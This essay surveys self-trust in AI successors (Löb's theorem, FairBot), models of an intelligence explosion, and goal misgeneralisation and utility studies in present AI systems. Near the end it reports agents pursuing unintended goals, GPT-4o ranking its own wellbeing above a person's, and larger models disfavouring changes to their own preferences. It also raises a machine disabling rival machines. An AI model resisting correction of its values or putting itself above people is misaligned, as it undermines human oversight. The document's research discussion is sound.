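### What Löb's theorem prevents

The fourth step relies on results by Kurt Gödel, Martin Löb and others, and Löb's theorem is the one that bears most directly on whether an agent can trust its successor. Let S be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. For any statement φ, let □φ mean "S proves φ". The theorem, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, give it, is:

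If S proves (□φ → φ), then S proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, S can prove that a statement is true if S proves it only when S can already prove the statement itself. If S could prove this for every statement, including a contradiction, S would prove the contradiction.

The proof uses a sentence L that means "if S proves L, then φ". Suppose S proves L. S can then prove that it proves L, so by the meaning of L it proves φ. By assumption, φ is true if S proves it, so φ is true. So φ holds if S proves L, which is what L means. S can carry out the same reasoning, so it proves L, and therefore φ.

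An agent might act only when it can prove in S that the action will achieve its goal. It might also want to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule.

1. The agent cannot list the successor's actions in advance. If it could, it would hardly need the successor.
2. It does know that the successor will take an action only after proving in S that the action achieves the goal.
3. To approve the successor, it needs to know that any action with such a proof really does achieve the goal.
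4. By Löb's theorem, it can establish this in S only for actions that it could already prove would work.

The agent therefore cannot give its successor general permission to act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) extends the problem to a machine that rewrites its own code, because such a machine cannot prove that even its present reasoning is sound. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound, so the agent could give its successor fewer axioms. But if each generation has one fewer than the last, an agent that starts with ten extra axioms can approve only ten generations.

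Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, and they call a design that can safely approve successors like itself a "tiling agent", as LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in 2013, and it can be avoided in some cases. *Paradoxes of rational agency* reports that they constructed two endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own beliefs, and proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle.

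An agent might test its successor instead of trying to prove it sound. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) shows that no automatic check that always reaches a decision can approve every real improvement to a program and nothing else. The proof constructs a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check approves it and well if the check rejects it. The result holds even if the check can make random choices and err up to a third of the time. A perfect check is possible if it only has to judge performance on a limited test, but the paper also constructs a series of updates that each score better on the test and perform worse in reality.

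These results make perfect checking impossible, but a cautious agent could still approve only the updates it can verify. It would reject many good ones, which would slow its improvement without making it unsafe. Similarly, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the obstacles limit recursive self-improvement "without precluding its existence". Present systems change themselves without such proof. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code and favour changes that raise their benchmark scores, although a high score doesn't reliably predict further improvement.

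### Programs that cooperate by proof

Tivy cites Löb's theorem as a reason machines could not secure cooperation by proving things about each other's code. In one important case, the theorem makes this possible.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way end up with 1 point each.

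Suppose instead that the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then adding even an irrelevant comment to one copy would end the cooperation, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

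It isn't obvious what two FairBots would do, since each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. If there is a proof of A, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, a proof of B makes A true.
2. A proof of "A and B" supplies a proof of each, so if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
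3. Arithmetic can prove step 2. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
4. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

As long as arithmetic is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. Two FairBots can cooperate even if different programmers wrote them in different languages. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also assumes soundness when it restates the proof. The Löbian obstacle does not stop FairBot because FairBot only has to act on a proof when it finds one, not prove that its own reasoning is sound.

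Machines that could do this might form a single authority without having the same goal. But Barasz and colleagues say that their result does not yet show that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate. The programs must see each other's real code, and finding the proofs could take impractically long. In games with several acceptable agreements, the proofs do not determine which one the players should choose. It is also unclear how three programs would divide a fixed prize that any two of them could take by forming a majority.

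### Trusting a later self without proof

People often trust their future judgment without being able to prove that it will be right. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a short version of *Logical Induction* (2016), gives a mathematical account of how a machine might do the same. It treats the machine's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. The machine is a "logical inductor" if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. The paper proves that a computer program can meet this standard.

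A logical inductor learns to handle questions about itself. For example, a statement might be true only if the inductor gives it a probability below 80% on a certain day. High confidence either way would make the inductor wrong. Over a series of such statements, the probabilities it assigns approach 80%.

The machine also comes to trust its later beliefs. If it learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 70%, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 70% now. This works only if its knowledge of its later beliefs is inexact, because if it knew them exactly, it could answer some trick questions about those beliefs better than its later self could.

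Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their machine uses resources inefficiently and does not make decisions. Most of its good properties appear only in the long run, with no guarantee that this will be soon. It also trusts a later stage of the same reasoning process, which is easier than trusting a successor with a new design. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the wider difficulties an agent faces when it has to reason about itself as part of the physical world.

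No one has shown how an agent could efficiently establish that a much more capable successor will reason well and keep its goal. Trust that falls short of proof may be enough for a few generations, but small risks accumulate. If each redesign has an independent 1% chance of changing the goal, the original goal has a 37% chance of surviving 100 redesigns, compared with 99% if the risk is 0.01%. A redesign that changed the goal would still leave only one agent unless the old version or some other rival survived.

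### Intelligence as a society

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) think it is a mistake to expect one giant mind. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the whole economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. They expect AI to continue this pattern, with intelligence "growing like a city" as billions of people and far more AI agents work together.

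Evans and colleagues find the same pattern inside AI systems. Two of the three, working with other researchers, studied the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B and found that the models produce something like a debate, questioning and correcting themselves from different points of view. Encouraging this debate made the models more accurate. Evans and colleagues say that it also emerges when developers reward a model only for correct answers. Agents can now copy themselves, give the copies different subtasks and combine the results.

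This is good evidence that a powerful intelligence might consist of many parts, but a system with many parts can still have a single authority. The debate inside a reasoning model ends in one answer, and a city of many people usually has one government. Evans and colleagues also observe that a corporation or a state can act as one agent although no member fully controls it.

The comparison with evolution even gives some support to the idea of a single agent. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter from Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?*, treats AI as one of life's major transitions. In the standard account of these transitions, which it cites, things that once reproduced independently combine into a larger one that can reproduce only as a whole, as cells did when they formed animals. If AI followed that pattern completely, the society of minds might become a single individual.

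Evans and colleagues want institutions to prevent that concentration of power. They recommend that AI systems with different values check one another, much as courts and legislatures do. People would have little need to arrange AI systems this way if the systems were bound to stay divided.

### Whether it matters that goals come from outside

Even if makers with different goals produce many superintelligences, as the sceptic may still expect, these need not all survive. If ten companies built ten machines with different goals, one might disable the other nine. Wolpert's limit of one universal inference device does not determine who would govern.

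A maker can also give many copies the same goal, but whether the copies cooperate depends on the goal's wording. Two copies with identical code that run dams on the same river have reason to share the water well if each one's goal is to maximize the valley's total electricity output, but they may fight over the water if each one's goal is to maximize output at its own dam.

Agents with different goals might also do better by agreeing than by fighting. Suppose the electricity machine and the salmon machine compete for control of the dam, and both have reliable forecasts of wet and dry weeks. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning and running the dam for its own goal. On average, a fight leads to 3.5 units of electricity and 6.25 surviving nests a week. If they instead agree to release the water in every dry week and in nine out of ten wet weeks, the averages rise to 3.75 units and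 6.35 nests, so both do better even if the fight itself caused no losses.

The agreement would need enforcement, because whichever machine controlled the gate would have a reason to break it. The two machines could build a third to run the dam as agreed, then hand over control. A single authority would then run the dam, although two machines with opposed goals had created it and both might still exist. To hand over control safely, each would have to be confident that the new machine would keep to the agreement, which raises the problem of trusting a successor again.

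## Models and measurements of recursive self-improvement

A machine that redesigns itself quickly has less time to check whether it can trust its successor, but it can also gain a larger lead over its rivals. Almost any final goal gives it an instrumental reason to become more capable. But its knowledge is limited, and it can't learn everything it needs to know by thinking harder. Having to wait for evidence might prevent an intelligence explosion or only slow one down.

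### Chollet's argument and the replies

In a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a brain's intelligence cannot grow independently of its body, surroundings and culture. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also wrote that children who grow up in the wild do not develop human intelligence, and that people with exceptional IQs do not take over the world. He concluded that tuning a brain cannot make it arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up a conveyor belt does not speed up the whole factory. In his view, civilisation already improves itself and its progress has been linear, with physics advancing about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the half-century before.

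In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an interview clip from AI Podcast, Chollet accepts that self-improvement is real. He says it typically does not lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into a bottleneck.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that our world is not a random draw from all possible problems. His example is Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts the next toss of a possibly biased coin. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

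(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's estimate gets close to that figure within a couple of hundred tosses. A predictor set to 73% in advance would do better at first, but it would fail on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, whose frequency the rule can also estimate. The rule therefore needs some experience, but not much. For the same reason, Yudkowsky thinks it matters little if a machine needs three days to learn to use an octopus's body. A proof that a machine needs some experience does not show that this need would slow it down much.

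He also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go far better than any human after three days of playing against itself. This is good evidence that a machine does not need people's accumulated knowledge of a subject. It is weaker evidence that a machine can do without contact with the world, because the program could work out who had won from the rules of Go, while a biologist has no such rules for working out whether a drug works.

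Chollet's point about people with high IQs seems the weakest part of his case. Yudkowsky notes that Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so we cannot infer the effects of larger differences from the small ones between people. Chollet also argues that building a superhuman AI takes a whole civilisation, so no single AI could build a better one. Yudkowsky answers that brains combine inefficiently. For example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of players who had help from four chess masters and discussed their moves online.

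Chollet claims that human brains have never been much of a bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who think a thousand times faster than we do and have computers, but cannot run new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI might progress only 50 times faster, because they would have to rely on smaller computing experiments. If their way of working did not change, a 50-fold gain would imply that about 2% of present research time is spent on things that faster thinking cannot shorten. If that share were 30%, progress could speed up at most 3.3-fold, however fast they thought.

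In a post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone is not usually what lets individuals change history. But he thinks that even a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were large and fast enough. He also thinks that science accelerates because it produces its own tools, as when quantum physics helps build computers that then help physicists.

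Yudkowsky cites the exponential growth of world economic output as evidence against linear progress. He grants that recent science has progressed roughly linearly, and blames bureaucracy. Neither measure shows whether discoveries speed up later discoveries, because the number of researchers has grown too. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), cite an estimate that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. On that estimate, adding researchers kept progress steady.

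### What computation can add to data

Benthall argues that a machine cannot improve its predictions much by altering only itself. Of the factors he considers, only data has no upper bound on how much it could help. He does not say how hard better data would be to get, because that depends on the machine's surroundings. More data from a biased sample can make predictions worse.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, use a theorem of information theory to make a similar point. Let X be some fact about the world, Y the data a machine has about it, and Z anything the machine computes from those data alone. The data-processing inequality says that

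I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. Suppose one of eight wells is contaminated, each is equally likely, and a machine's records rule out four of them. The records provide 1 of the 3 bits it needs. No calculation on those records can narrow the list any further, but a water sample from one of the remaining wells would.

The inequality limits how much information the data contain, but a machine may be using only a little of it. If the records gave the name of the well in cipher, they would contain all 3 bits, but only a machine that could break the cipher would benefit. Zenil and colleagues accept this point. With limited computing power, a better search method can extract more of the information already in the data. A superintelligence might therefore learn much more than people have from the same evidence.

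The limit matters more for a language model that trains its successor on text it generated. A successor that reproduced that text's patterns exactly would be no improvement, and in practice successors also make mistakes. Suppose a model correctly assigns a 1% probability to a flood on any given day, and its successor is trained only on 100 days generated by the model. There is a 37% chance that none of those days contains a flood. A successor that copied the frequencies would then assign floods a probability of zero, and so would every later model trained the same way. Researchers call such losses "model collapse".

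Zenil and colleagues leave open the possibility of self-improvement, but argue that a machine needs some way to discover that it is wrong, such as an experiment, a measurement of performance or a proof checker. It could use all of these without human help. Generating ideas has become easy, so they expect the bottleneck to shift to testing them.

They also show that a machine can correct its errors with less and less outside contact, as long as that contact does not shrink too quickly. In their simple model, each generation replaces a share of its predecessor's beliefs with accurate information from outside. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 generations, and the error keeps shrinking toward zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half of the error always remains.

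### The Archimedes argument

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, also argues that a superintelligence would start from what its contemporaries know and would have to wait for experiments to go further. Luuk's example is Archimedes, who was probably as brilliant as Leibniz or Einstein but did not discover relativity. He had no algebraic notation, no calculus, no long records of the planets' positions and no experiments on the speed of light. Counting relativity as the thousandth step from prehistoric knowledge, Luuk puts Archimedes at about step 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950.

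The argument about experiments is convincing. But people invented algebraic notation and calculus mainly by thinking, so a mind with thousands of years to think might have produced them in Archimedes' Syracuse. Two of Luuk's other examples of what Archimedes missed, the normal distribution and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, are also mathematical. A superintelligence built today would also start with modern physics and all its recorded data, so we cannot infer from the example how many useful discoveries it could already make.

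Luuk also simulates agents that choose which hypotheses to test. An agent with intelligence q, between 0 and 1, picks the best available hypothesis with probability q and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

q + (1 − q) × r

An agent with q = 0.9 therefore makes progress faster than one with q = 0.1, but less than nine times as fast. Its advantage is 4.8-fold if a tenth of the hypotheses are productive and only 1.7-fold if half are, so intelligence helps more when productive hypotheses are rarer. Each test takes the same time whichever agent chooses it, so even an agent that always picks the best hypothesis needs 902 units of time in the simulated physical world, compared with 9.4 in the digital one, where tests are 100 times faster.

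The nine-fold limit comes from setting ordinary intelligence at 0.1, and a lower value would raise the limit. The minimum time applies only if the tests run one after another. An agent that ran several at once, or designed one experiment to answer several questions, would finish sooner, although some tests would still have to wait for the results of others. Luuk expects breakthroughs in the physical world to take months or years and describes the result as an explosion in slow motion. He accepts that progress could be much faster in purely digital domains.

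### When each gain speeds up the next

The simplest argument for an intelligence explosion leaves out experiments. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) traces it to Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems then take over the research and run on the computers they design. After two years they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, with the total time approaching four years.

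Hutter, who devised AIXI, distinguishes a speed explosion, in which minds run faster and faster, from an intelligence explosion. If a whole simulated society sped up this way, its members might notice no change, while people outside would see activity too rapid to follow. To a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than we do, a one-day test would feel like almost three years.

Hutter considers whether intelligence might have an upper limit. It does on the measure he and Shane Legg proposed, since no agent can score higher than AIXI. But practical effects can keep growing as a score nears its maximum. If a machine's success rate on each step of a plan rises from 99% to 99.9%, its chance of completing 500 steps without a mistake rises from 0.7% to 61%.

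Economists who study research use a model that allows for diminishing returns. Let A be the capability of AI systems and R the research input. The growth rate of A is then

growth rate = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to have more people or machines doing research at the same time, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as A rises.

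If AI systems do the research, R can rise in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Solomonoff's argument corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, and the total time converges to 3.4 times the first doubling. If the first doubling took a year, A would be a thousand times higher after about 3.3 years. Physical limits would stop the process before A became infinite, but those limits are far above the performance of present computers.

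Growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than β, even if each improvement is harder to find than the last. If β is greater than λ, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that growth in machine intelligence is unlikely to accelerate for long enough to make machines vastly more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first, so discoveries get harder to make over time. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. He thinks replacing human researchers with machines would not remove this problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject rather than the researchers.

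Thorstad's main example from computing is Moore's law, under which chip capacity doubled about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to maintain that pace rose 18-fold. Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion requires that improvement become easier as intelligence grows. He supports this by supposing that capacity doubled under roughly constant effort, but Thorstad rightly replies that the effort was not constant.

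But the same figures can also support the case for an explosion. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled a little more than four times. If λ is 1, β was therefore about 0.2, well below the point at which growth stops accelerating. If the ability to do chip research had risen in proportion to chip capacity, each doubling would have taken less time than the last.

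Thorstad also objects that the number of transistors on the best circuits rose 33 million-fold in 50 years, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. But an explosion would require much less. With β at 0.2, growth would accelerate if that increase in transistors made machines more than about 30 times as productive at chip research. It is harder to judge whether extra hardware helps that much, and the argument depends more on this than on whether research has diminishing returns.

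He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in weather forecasting, protein folding, chess and Go. The result for the two games depends on the scale used, the Elo rating system, in which a 400-point lead means that the stronger player should outscore the weaker by ten to one. A program that gained 400 points every decade would improve linearly in rating, but would keep outscoring its version from ten years before by ten to one.

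Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks resembles Chollet's. If a machine can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Like Ramez Naam, Thorstad points to the time that energy, mining and factories take. Such delays are a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion that takes years than to one that takes days, because over years people or machines can work on a bottleneck once they know where it is.

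Chalmers supported his version of the argument by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He considered Turing only slightly better at designing machines, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns would stay high through many rounds of improvement.

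### How far thinking can replace experiments

If experiments are indispensable and their number is fixed, extra thinking adds nothing to the research input R, so R stays the same while improvements become harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of capability takes 1.41 times as long as the last. Capability still rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls.

Between these extremes, thinking can replace some experiments. One common way to represent this is

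R = C^s × E^(1 − s)

where C is the amount of thinking, E is the amount of experiment and s is the weight on thinking. If C rises in proportion to A and E is fixed, growth accelerates when λ × s is greater than β. The table uses λ = 1 and β = 0.5 and counts the first doubling as one unit of time.

| Role of a fixed supply of experiments | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
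|---|---|---|
| Thinking can replace them completely | 0.71 | 3.3 |
| Thinking has a weight of 70% | 0.87 | 5.8 |
| Thinking has a weight of 50% | 1 | 10 |
| Thinking has a weight of 30% | 1.15 | 20 |
| Extra thinking adds nothing | 1.41 | 75 |

This formula is generous to thinking, because enough of it can make up for any shortage of experiments. A stricter formula with the same weights as the second row is

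R = 1 / (0.7/C + 0.3/E)

If C and E both start at 1, a little extra thinking helps as much as in the second row. But R never exceeds 3.3, however much thinking the machine adds. Growth may accelerate at first, but each doubling eventually takes 1.41 times as long as the last.

The supply of experiments could grow, since machines could build more laboratories. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of all factories do so. The number of factories then doubles about every 2.5 years. If the number of experiments grew at that rate and were the only limit on research, A would eventually double every 1.25 years with λ = 1 and β = 0.5. This growth would be very rapid but steady, and it would accelerate only if machines also found ways to build laboratories or run experiments faster.

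*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the growth model to technology in general, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. With these values, each doubling of technology would take about three times as long as the last, even if research input rose in proportion to technology, so advances in technology would not be enough to accelerate further progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect rapid progress because they think the supply of AI researchers would grow much faster than technology as a whole.

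They estimate that a century of progress in ten years would require research effort to rise about 600-fold over the decade. Their conservative scenario begins when AI systems match humanity's combined research effort. Effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which in their model produces more than 300 years of progress.

They acknowledge that this leaves out experiments. To include them, they give thinking a weight of 70%, because wages make up about 70% of research spending. If the supply of experiments is fixed, by their method thinking must then rise about 7,400-fold. They allow for 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million.

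The result depends heavily on the formula. Spending shares can be used to estimate roughly how much a little more thinking would help now, but not how much a ten million-fold increase would help. Under the stricter formula with the same 70% weight, unlimited thinking would initially speed up technological progress only about 2.5-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a model where most of the extra researchers wait for experiments that must run in sequence. Ten million times as much effort then raises the growth rate only a little more than tenfold, before they account for ideas becoming harder to find. They concede that their case is no longer clear under this model.

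They also give reasons to expect thinking to replace many experiments. Machines could reanalyse old data, simulate chemistry and materials, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most informative experiments. Progress in some fields could also make up for delays in others. These are good reasons to reject the strictest version of the sceptic's argument. But a simulation is reliable only where someone already understands the process well, so simulations help least with the unfamiliar parts of nature where experiments matter most.

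### Mathematics and code

A computer can check a formal mathematical proof without observations of the outside world. A theorem already follows from its axioms, so the data-processing inequality does not prevent a machine from finding it by computation alone. A machine could set itself problems, attempt proofs and learn from those that pass the check. Zenil and colleagues count a proof checker as a source of genuine correction because it does not depend on the model's evaluation of its own work.

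A program is easier for a machine to test when someone can state exactly what the program should do. For example, a machine can run a sorting program, confirm that the output is in order and measure the time it took. Testing whether a program meets its users' needs is harder, because the machine has to find out what those needs are.

AI research falls in between. Its products are mostly code, but researchers usually can't prove that a new training method will work better. They have to train a system and test it, often waiting days for the result. These experiments need chips rather than a river or laboratory, so the earlier question about a fixed supply of experiments becomes one about a fixed supply of computing power.

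MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a possible "software feedback loop", in which AI systems improve AI software without any new hardware. They point out that most inventions that help researchers do not start such a loop. The first successful office photocopier presumably helped its makers design the next one, but the effect died out almost at once. For AI software, they cite estimates that doubling research effort generally more than doubles performance or efficiency. They put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

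The loop would eventually run out of improvements, but perhaps not soon. One very rough estimate is that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, a gap that would take about 17 doublings of efficiency to close. Suppose the first doubling takes three months, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5. The gap then closes in about ten months if thinking can fully replace computing experiments, but in about 190 years if those experiments are indispensable and their supply is fixed. Real research probably lies well between these extremes, so an estimate of how fast software alone could improve is of little use without an estimate of how far researchers can make do with fewer or smaller training runs.

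### What the measurements cover

Measurements of AI progress often track the inputs to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse reported in 2025 that the computation used to train notable models had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that better methods were reducing the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. In an informal, self-reported estimate, the AI company Anthropic found that improvements made after the main training run added another factor of three.

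One estimate combines the growth in efficiency with a 2.5-fold annual increase in the computing power available for running models, and concludes that the number of AI systems working at a given level could grow 25-fold a year. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. The accompanying claim that AI research effort is growing more than 600 times faster compares the percentage increases of 2,400% and 4%. Measured in doublings, the growth is about 80 times faster, which is still a very large difference, though it assumes that research effort rises in line with the number of copies.

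These trends do not show that AI is speeding up its own improvement, because companies were also spending more and hiring more people, which can produce rapid growth without any feedback from AI. To establish a feedback loop, researchers would have to show that AI systems were raising the pace of research by more than the extra money and staff could explain. To establish an explosion, they would also have to show that each such gain made the next one come sooner. The proportion of code or experiments that AI systems handle is not enough to show either, because people may still do the slowest part of the work.

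Zenil and colleagues tested more narrowly whether language models predict the way Solomonoff's ideal method does. They gave 26 versions of language models sequences of digits produced by small programs and asked for the next digit. They compared the models with a simple code that, much like Laplace's rule, predicts from how often each digit has appeared. Any predictor that gives this code a weight of at least 10% can fall behind it by at most 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, every model trailed by more than that, the best by 4.5 bits and the median by 36.5, so the median model had given the actual sequence a probability about 100 billion times lower than the simple code did.

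This is good evidence that training a model to predict text does not by itself produce an ideal predictor. It is weaker evidence about whether AI systems can do research, because the models had only 0.8 to 35 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and had to predict digits without writing or running programs. Zenil and colleagues regard systems that combine language models with explicit programs and rules as better, though still limited, candidates for working out the mechanisms behind data. Their examples are Fable and Astra, two systems from leading AI developers.

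## What present AI systems show about goals and unity

Most developers do not write down a utility function like the dam machine's. They train a system by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well, and any goals it has come from that process. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes reinforcement learning, a common kind of training, as a cycle in which a system observes, acts and receives a numerical reward, and learns to collect as much reward as it can. The designer chooses the reward, but the system may learn to earn it in a way the designer did not intend.

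### What the CoinRun agent learned

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the team later put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

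This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. A system in a new setting keeps its skills but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. The designers had specified the reward correctly, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, so the reward could not be used to tell them apart. The orthogonality thesis allows for skilled systems with goals that nobody wanted, and this agent is a small example.

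The goal of reaching the end wall would also have earned the same points, so the team tested for it by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent kept going right all 114 times. A second component of the agent guided its learning by estimating how much reward each position would lead to. This component gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The same reward had therefore produced two substitutes for the intended goal in different parts of one agent, moving right in one and reaching the wall in the other.

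In another of their games, an agent earned points for opening chests and used up one key on each. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The agent had come to pursue keys for their own sake, though their only value was in opening chests.

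More varied training can help. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines training in which levels that separate the two goals are rare. Standard training maximises average reward. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, an agent that never looks for it loses at most 0.1% of the available reward, so training barely penalises the wrong goal. The alternative is to minimise the worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In its experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always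 produce the behaviour the theory describes. Designers still have to think of a case that separates the two goals.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked how an agent's whole training history affects its goal. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in small mazes, then trained most of them on a second object. They then tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never met, and recorded which object it reached first.

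The agents were never trained to choose between two unfamiliar objects. Yet when Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs held back from the fitting, compared with 50% for guessing. Agents were still somewhat attracted to features of the first goal after the second stage of training, even if that stage never rewarded those features. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's preferences considerably. These are small networks in toy mazes, but the result suggests that a developer cannot tell what a system will pursue from its final reward alone.

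### Choices that fit a utility function

Language models go through several stages of training on far more varied material. Researchers have tried to find out what these models value by offering them choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of these outcomes by answering "A" or "B", and repeated the questions with the order swapped.

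For each model, the team then looked for a set of utilities that would explain its answers. Because the answers varied, they gave each outcome a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ instead of a single number. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

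No set of utilities would fit the answers of a model that chose at random. Utilities fit the answers of larger models better. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of the triples tested, whereas random answers would produce such a cycle in 25%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

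Some of the preferences were disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, the team fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln N + b

to the utility of saving N people in each one, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. Its choices also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It is hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI chose those rates.

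Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. We would expect this from the argument that an agent protects its goal, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that the result does not show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

### Choices that change with the question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the country comparison on GPT-4o but changed the available answers. On a four-point scale with no middle, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose the middle for every pair of the 11 countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers depend largely on how the question is asked.

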